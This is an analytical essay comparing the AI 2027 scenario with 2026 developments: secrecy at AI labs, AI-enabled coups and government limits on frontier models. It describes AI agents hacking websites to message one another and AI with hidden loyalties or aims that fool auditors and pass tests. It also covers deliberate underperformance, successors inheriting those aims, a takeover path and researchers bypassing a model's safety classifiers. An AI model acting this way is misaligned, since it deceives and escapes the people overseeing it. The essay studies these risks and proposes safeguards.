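In the scenario, serious secrecy does not begin until January 2027, when OpenBrain first withholds a model, but OpenBrain's real counterparts already have internal models ahead of their public ones. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, notes that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kokotajlo guessed in his essay that new capabilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears of them. The Navier–Stokes result confirms that there is a gap, but not how long it is. OpenAI published the result and took credit for it, which also suggests that the desire for credit is a motive for openness that the essay underrates.

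Companies have been slower to publish their failures. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a German website and used it to leave messages for one another, and the public learned of it in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps" (cited in Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also said that it doubted the industry could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

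Outside scrutiny is therefore stronger than in the story, but it depends heavily on the company's consent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, complains that OpenAI let METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing's chairman said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to it. The hearing took place while people still did most of the research, whereas Congress in the story starts asking questions only after a leak about an AI that already runs much of the company.

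It is uncertain how long they will go on doing it. Hobbhahn cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about an even chance that companies would automate the whole process by the end of 2028. For now the companies need their employees, who have been using their influence. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that in July more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

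The rivalry with China that decides the vote in the story also shapes the real debate. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. But real diplomacy has differed from the story. In the slowdown ending, Chinese and American diplomats consider several agreements in December 2027 but adopt none, and the two countries reach a deal only in mid-2028. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Such a system would not stop a race, but OpenBrain's committee might have learned through it that China's researchers were finding the same warning signs in their own AI.

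## AI-enabled coups: a small group with exclusive access

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, humans stay in control of AI, but a few members of the committee that runs it fantasise about ruling alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier coups needed, so one person might be able to seize power even in an established democracy. A single closed project would raise the risk considerably, but a company with customers and rivals could attempt a coup too. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, a writer known as nonplus gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend.

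### Why coups have needed people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Forces this small succeed only if the rest of the army stays out of it. Other units may stay out because they fear bloodshed, believe the plotters have wide support, or do not understand what is happening until it is over. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

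Officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong. If an AI official refused an order, its owner might replace it with another version without anyone else hearing about it.

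Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because enforcement takes too many officials, and this also protects people. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers in full, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against political opponents.

None of this is possible with the AI of 2025, when they wrote. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate how much labour such AI could supply from the computing power available to run it. By 2030 the largest AI company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million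 copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker, so together they could do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people.

About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end of the range, the company would have a quarter as many researchers, which would be formidable but not overwhelming. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible, because AI will probably become more efficient than the brain.

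### AI that is loyal to a leader

Suppose an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders, and the army is in too much of a hurry to argue. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. In some situations, the robots will carry out an illegal order. They could stage a coup without replacing the whole army, since a few battalions have often been enough when the others did not intervene.

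Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default. Military systems would attract a lot of scrutiny, and some leaders might prefer strict rules so that their successors do not inherit the same power. But even leaders who never think of a coup have reason to want subordinates who obey them. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each insist that the law is on their side. Most people would be uneasy about letting a machine choose between them, but a machine that always defers to its commander will also obey orders to carry out a coup.

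Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why autocrats in particular would want such machines. A general good enough to win wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. They could use AI to watch subordinates for signs of disloyalty, or to replace them with systems that are both loyal and competent.

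Gunitsky doubts that this will work, because a dictator who replaced his henchmen with AI would still have to trust the AI. He illustrates the problem with a fable by Stanisław Lem, in which a robot king has his courtiers killed and extends his own body through the whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams conspire against him. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as an instrument of repression. But the failures of present-day AI are only partial evidence against Davidson and colleagues, because their argument concerns much more capable AI.

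### AI with a secret loyalty

A ban on openly loyal AI would not stop someone from building AI with a secret loyalty. Such an AI would do its official job and pass its tests while serving someone else. Researchers can already build backdoors, which make a model misbehave on certain rare inputs. A secretly loyal AI would be more dangerous because it would pursue its master's interests even in situations nobody had planned for.

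In 2025 it would have been very hard to make a major AI system loyal to one person without anyone noticing, because it would have taken a lot of technical work. Once AI does the research, a chief executive no longer needs human accomplices. Each generation of AI can also help to build the next one with the same loyalty, until the armed forces buy a system that has it. An army that tested its purchases carefully might still miss the loyalty, because it would have entered the company's research systems years before.

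Auditors might find a hidden loyalty if they had enough access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could inspect the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is encouraging, but none of the teams faced an AI that surpassed human experts. If one project is far ahead, outside auditors have only weaker AI to help them, and the project's own auditing tools might share the hidden loyalty.

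### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Loyal AI would be much less useful to a plotter if everyone else had equally good AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) finds that AI helps authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps citizens organise and makes corruption harder to hide. These benefits to citizens depend on their access to AI, and would shrink if the government's AI were several years ahead of theirs.

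Access could narrow if rising costs leave fewer organisations developing the best AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of frontier development grows 2.5-fold every year. A government might also merge the developers, or the first company to automate its research might gain a large lead over the others. However, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by two-thirds every year, and more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Davidson and colleagues find this evidence less persuasive, because a group that reaches the same level a year or two later is still behind the leaders.

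Access could also narrow inside a project. Developers have good reason to restrict access to AI skills such as hacking and weapons design, and the public and most employees would lose access first. A chief executive could demand an exemption to save time, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Researchers currently need the best models to do their jobs, but they would no longer have that reason for access once AI did the research. A restriction meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists can therefore also keep it from people who might resist those in charge.

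These factors can strengthen one another. AI that openly obeys a chief executive could make later systems secretly loyal to that executive. Those systems could then deliberately underperform for everyone else, giving the executive exclusive access to their real abilities.

### One path, from appointment to coup

Davidson and colleagues combine all three in a story set in 2030. The US government brings frontier AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, to build superintelligence for national security. It appoints Nathan Reeves to lead the project and gives him very broad powers. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him.

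Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but fail to detect this loyalty, because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces then adopt the systems for drones, tanks and communications. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

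Reeves does not set out to become a dictator. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely coup leader is someone who at first wants much less power than they end up with, and who may sincerely believe that letting others have that power would be a disaster.

All four checks were gone by the end. The merger ended domestic competition. The outside testers were not good enough to provide any protection. The armed forces had no other AI with which to resist. Human cooperation remained necessary longest inside the project. Losing that check was decisive, because human researchers would have had to build the hidden loyalty and then keep quiet about it. A second supplier of military AI might have stopped the coup, and so might a rule requiring Reeves to get the legislature's approval before replacing his staff.

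Plotters could also use AI to stage a coup without robots. In another of the stories, most officers get strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers who want to remove the government take control of it and use it to tell everyone else that the coup already has broad support. The plotters still need some soldiers, but they use AI to persuade the others to stand aside.

### How a coup resembles an AI takeover

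An AI takeover could follow much the same course as Reeves's coup. The main difference is where the AI's aims come from.

| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI's aims | Training accidentally produces aims that nobody wanted | Someone deliberately makes the AI serve a person or small group |
| Why tests may miss the problem | The AI hides its aims | The AI hides whom it serves |
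| How the problem spreads | The AI builds successors with the same aims | The AI builds successors with the same loyalty |
| How it leads to power | Governments and armies come to depend on the AI | Governments and armies come to depend on the AI |
| Who rules afterwards | The AI | The person or group it serves |

The resemblance is closest for secret loyalties, which have to be hidden from testers. A head of state whose AI is openly loyal only needs to overrule the testers.

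Audits, monitoring and strong security help against both AI takeover and AI-enabled coups because the two dangers are so similar. Solving alignment, however, would prevent only AI takeover, since a coup plotter needs AI that reliably does what it is told. Even if alignment is not solved, someone might seize power with AI that only appears loyal, and rule until the AI seizes power from them.

It is doubtful that a human dictatorship would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers. If it did, and were a tenth as bad as a takeover, anyone who put the chance of a takeover above 10% would have a reason to prefer the dictatorship. But most people would oppose the plot, so the plotter could not let them supervise the AI and would have to trust it completely just as it gained the most power. If the AI then handed over that power as instructed, it was probably trustworthy all along,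 and a takeover was never very likely.

### Why it might last

Past dictators had to keep their generals and police content. According to Davidson and colleagues, a coup leader with enough AI could replace everyone, including accomplices, and would no longer have to bargain with anyone. AI systems could also keep pursuing the leader's goals far into the future.

Whether outsiders could end such a regime depends partly on where the coup happened. If it happened in the country that leads in AI, the new ruler might go on to dominate the rest of the world. If the ruler controlled only one state, foreign governments could still intervene, unless they had signed a treaty not to interfere and could not get out of it.

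### The 23% estimate

The 23% estimate by nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so it is not the overall chance of this outcome. Someone who thought superintelligence was 80% likely, and gave alignment a 50% chance of success if it came, would put the overall chance at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The strict threshold of 25 people includes the committee of ten to twenty in *AI 2027* but excludes an oligarchy of 200.

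More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. They are less likely because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

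The figures are one person's judgement, combining gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but small errors also multiply. If a route requires three steps and each has a 50% chance, the route has a 12.5% chance. If each step has a 60% chance, that rises to nearly 22%. nonplus therefore gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because the argument that governments can stop companies does not depend on exact numbers.

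### Could a company overpower its government?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is less sure that a government could stop a company. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI in software security, auditing, policing and war. Relying on AI for protection is safest when defenders can choose between several suppliers of equally good AI, as they still could when Cotra wrote in June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability for about two years, and ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable.

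As in *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI greatly accelerates AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over the research.

If that happened, everyone else's AI might be too weak to defend against the leader's. Cotra describes two ways the company could then endanger the state. It could supply the police and armed forces with AI loyal to the chief executive, so that the government would in effect depend on double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

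The disagreement with nonplus is mainly about time. A government with years to watch a company grow can regulate it, break it up or take it over. A government with only a few months must realise that the company is becoming dangerous while relying on the company's AI for advice. Cotra does not say how likely this is, but says it depends on how fast AI progresses once AI does the research.

One of Cotra's readers thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch would decide what the models were trained to value and when to release them. The danger would then no longer come from the company, and the outcome would be closer to the scenario in which a head of government and an AI company work together.

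### How much of the risk needs a non-market regime

Three of the five coup stories in *AI-Enabled Coups* begin with a government that centralises AI development. In the fourth, a company with trillions of dollars in revenue and investment builds an army of small drones when the government tries to break the company up. In the fifth, officers exploit an AI adviser even though the military buys from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that their analysis does not depend on there being a single project, although one would make the risk significantly higher.

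The estimate by nonplus cannot settle the question, because it groups the routes by who takes power, not by how they organised the research. If every route except the company-only ones needed a non-market regime, about 15 of the 23 percentage points would depend on one. The real share must be smaller, because an autocracy could let private companies compete and then take over the winner. A democratic leader needs only one leading company as a partner, and that company could have rivals and paying customers until the coup.

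Markets can also remove the need for human cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and citizens. Organisations that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose to competitors that replaced them. As AI took over, voting and consumer choice would have much less effect, and companies that profited from the change would spend money to influence politics. Humans could lose power permanently without a coup or a single centralised AI project. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes the related historical argument that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions and may not outlast them.

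The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Hadshar about a version in which a few people gain from this process. In this scenario, the executives of one AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. Elections continue, and voters choose whoever offers them the most generous benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Most people accept this because they are getting richer. The company would first have to grow enormously. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

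A closed, non-market project adds most to the risk of coups that rely on exclusive access or secretly loyal AI, because both are easier when nobody outside has comparable AI. It adds less to the risk from openly loyal AI, which a head of state could demand from competing suppliers. Competition between companies or armies can also increase how quickly AI replaces the people who might have refused to take part in a coup.

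### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on rules now, before AI can help much with a coup. The rules should require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. They should also prevent anyone from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup alone, and require armies to buy from several independent developers. Companies could write such rules into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how their AI should behave.

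Enforcing the rules would require independent audits with full access to training data, and security measures that constrain senior executives as well as spies. Separate teams should control different stages of development, so that no one person can alter the whole process. Another team should try to defeat these protections before anyone relies on them.

Access should also be wide enough for people to keep one another in check, but it cannot be equally wide for every skill.

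| What the AI can do | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Design weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Find and exploit software flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, and others later |
| Do AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Give strategic advice | The public if possible, or at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

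Davidson and colleagues would rather avoid a centralised project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If a government sets one up, they want legislators and courts to oversee it.

Cotra suggests that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check that they complied. The sales rule would reduce exclusive access without requiring several companies to stay similarly capable, which Cotra thinks would be hard to arrange and would leave less time for safety work. But it conflicts with the table, because a model that can design weapons would also have to go on sale. A company might also evade the rule by charging a price nobody could pay.

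### Objections to the safeguards

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup could first abolish the rules against one. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that it would take more than one person to cancel some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. They also expect many plotters to be opportunists. Someone like Reeves, who never planned a coup, might not attempt one if it meant dismantling several safeguards in public first. This is plausible for a chief executive, but less so for a popular president who has already weakened the courts.

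Requiring AI to obey the law leaves open who interprets the law. A leader with exclusive access to a brilliant AI lawyer might find loopholes that military AI would accept but no human soldier would take seriously. A leader could also change the law first, as elected governments that dismantle democracy often do. Giving AI more freedom to refuse orders would help, but whoever decided when it should refuse would gain a great deal of political influence.

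Fear of a coup can also make one more likely. A politician who believes the other side might use AI to seize power has a reason to put allies in charge of AI companies, and can call this a precaution. Rules that give every party some oversight are safer than rules that rely on choosing trustworthy people.

Another of Cotra's readers asked why companies should ever build AI that can match human AI researchers, since most of these trade-offs arise only once such AI exists. Stopping earlier would avoid them but would require an agreement that rival companies and countries could trust.

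Governments do not seem well prepared for any of this. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which government powers would be useful in various AI crises and whether officials could use them in time. In a pilot study, existing institutions looked less able to improvise a response to concentrated power or loss of control than to a biological or cyber emergency. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 powers, with at most two ratings each, so the paper presents the results as illustrations. In one power-concentration scenario, none of the 13 was indispensable. The paper suggests that its list of powers may have a gap, or that the problem may not call for an emergency response. If power accumulates slowly and legally, officials may never declare an emergency.

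Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels, but they designed these mainly for democracies. One of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate is an autocracy that gets ahead, and a dictator has little reason to adopt contracts, audits or legislative oversight that would limit his power.

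## The government limits on frontier models in 2026

In the coup scenarios, a few people have AI that nobody else can use. A mild version of this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic decided that a new model was too good at hacking to sell to the public. In June the US Commerce Department made the company withdraw two successors for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request. Each time, for a few weeks or months, only a small group could use the strongest models. Research stayed commercial, though, with rival companies still raising private money and releasing competing models. By August the White House had a say in who got new models first, under rules it refused to publish, which was the closest resemblance to a closed project.

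| Model | Who could use it | Who decided | Legal basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, with about 150 more invited in June | Anthropic | None needed, since a company can choose its customers | No general release, but a successor with safeguards went on sale after nine weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers from 12 June, then a few US organisations (Mythos 5 only) from 26 June | Commerce Department | Export control law, though lawyers doubt that it applies | Until 1 July |
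| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners known to the government | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | From 26 June until at least 8 July |

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at finding security flaws because it is good at understanding and changing complicated software. Anthropic thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, so it offered Mythos only to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use.

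The argument for this restriction is that it lets defenders start early and repair their software before attackers get the same tools. Attackers can exploit a flaw until users have installed the repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other developers will have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some may release them without safeguards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The scans produced 6,202 reports of serious flaws. Reviewers, most of them from independent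 security firms, had checked 1,752 of these reports, found that about 91% described real flaws and confirmed 62% as serious.

Repairs were much slower, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's figures of 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures across all severities. Anthropic says that the maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably misses some patches. But it also says that several maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start is much less useful when maintainers are already overloaded.

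Wider access might have helped here. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. They were mostly fixing their own code, which is quicker than persuading a volunteer to fix theirs, so the comparison with 97 is not a fair test of the two models. It does suggest that giving a decent tool to the people who maintain the code can matter more than giving the best one to a few organisations.

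Anthropic accepts that Glasswing was too small. It says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 or so partners it had invited by June were about one in a thousand. The choices were good, since so many people depend on these partners' software, but a private company made them, and a hospital or small software firm that it left out had nobody to appeal to.

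Outsiders could check little of what they were told about Mythos. Anthropic published a long report on its tests, and says Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The details of most flaws the model found had to stay secret until someone fixed them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the programme a fantastic publicity move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects to having to take the company's data on trust. Mozilla's figures are some evidence that Mythos is better, but they compare it only with an older Claude model, not with a competitor's.

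### A request and an executive order

In late April the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, gives two apparent reasons. Officials feared that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the second reason, telling Axios, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

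No law allowed the White House to block the expansion, so Anthropic could have refused. But it was already fighting the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Meanwhile, staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) were testing Mythos, and the White House was reportedly working on guidance to let more agencies use it. Governments often want to keep dangerous tools to themselves, usually for good reasons, but exclusive government access to frontier models would also begin with the government restricting others' access while expanding its own.

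On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its 150 additional partners, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before their other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order also directs agencies to help small defenders, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

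All of this is voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft, which the administration scrapped in May, proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the courts would have stopped the president from creating one without a statute.

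### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

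The concern involved researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable did not take that ability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone test Anthropic's account.

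The legal basis was questionable. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China but had never sent one this broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found it plausible that the department had the authority, but found the facts unclear.

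The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot releases anything in this sense, because the user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories train their own models on such answers, so access to a model is almost as good as having its weights. But the department's rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

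The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). If the laboratory had been a secret state one, there would have been no customers to go to court and probably no letter to read.

On 26 June the government allowed a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again, but kept its limits on Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how to release future models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming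 work more often.

For those 18 days, the order made access more unequal. Its terms let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models, while the public and most defenders could not. The damage was limited because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and competitors also had good models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the response was blunt because there was no trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks, and there were no proportionate remedies when someone found a problem. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and transparent rules.

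### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the partners, and that the news leaked to the press before OpenAI confirmed it. The company did not want such vetting to be "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

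Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. This fits his argument in April that the cure for the "ring of power" is to share the technology widely. But OpenAI also limits access when it thinks the risk is high enough. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Altman said OpenAI was giving a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders". The companies and the government agreed that some models were too dangerous to sell freely, but disagreed about which ones and who should decide.

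### Licensing in practice

By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could get early access to the latest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these decisions themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

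The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models already released. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Chinese developers don't want this, so the framework may hold back American defenders but not a foreign competitor.

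Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. He thinks no single step created a licensing system, but OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after the government shut down Anthropic's models. The think tank is a progressive critic of Trump, but others with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order was really an involuntary approval system and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it.

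Conner worries most about the government having discretion without rules. An administration could secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election but not the other, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But Davidson and colleagues recommended giving all political parties access to AI that offers strategic advice, and the public cannot check whether an unpublished framework would allow giving access to only some parties. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power, require disclosure and provide access to the courts.

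In October, Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, and whether companies covered by the framework could share models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

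Licensing is a convincing description of this for June and July, when a company had to wait for the government before it could sell its model. The months since are harder to judge, because outsiders would not necessarily know if the government had delayed other models under the framework, and so cannot confirm that it delayed none.

The safety accord that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September is also voluntary, as are Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow development. An agreement among leading companies could make them behave more like a single project, especially if they also agreed on whom to exclude. A slowdown by itself would probably make capability less concentrated, because companies and countries outside the agreement would have time to catch up.

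### How closely this resembles a closed project

Competition, the first of the four checks, survived. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Transformer reports that Google, which sells rival models, invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the spring, and that Anthropic was seeking another $50 billion from investors. The government had not merged the companies or taken over their research, despite the proposals for nationalisation.

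Outsiders could scrutinise the companies' work much better than the government's. Before Anthropic released Fable, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found a weakness afterwards. Nobody outside the government could examine the classified test or the framework in the same way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as moving quietly from open politics into national security. People in other countries lose most from this, because an American order can end their access and they cannot vote for the officials who issue it.

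Defence was only partly distributed, because most of the world's defenders never had Mythos. They did have other models that could find many flaws, and the best of these were not much less capable than Mythos. The government still needed human cooperation. It relied on Anthropic's engineers to build the new classifier, and Anthropic promised to assign staff to work with official testers. A draft White House memo told agencies to use several AI suppliers, one of the safeguards against coups that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

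A government can, however, concentrate capability without centralising research. If every company has to ask the same office who may use its best model, having several companies gives customers little protection. In 2026 the office had limited power, and it had early access for up to 30 days, a small advantage at that year's pace of progress. If AI research ran ten times faster, as it does in *AI 2027* by the summer of 2027, the same 30 days would be worth about ten months.

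## Open-weight models and distributed defence

The American limits of 2026 did not affect models that people had already downloaded. Supporters of open-weight models see them as a safeguard against concentrated capability, because people with strong AI of their own can resist someone who misuses AI. In 2026 the best open models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That is probably close enough to help people defend software, but there is much less reason to expect open models to help against engineered pathogens. Having many AI systems also gives no protection against a fault that all of them share.

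### OpenAI's founding case for distribution

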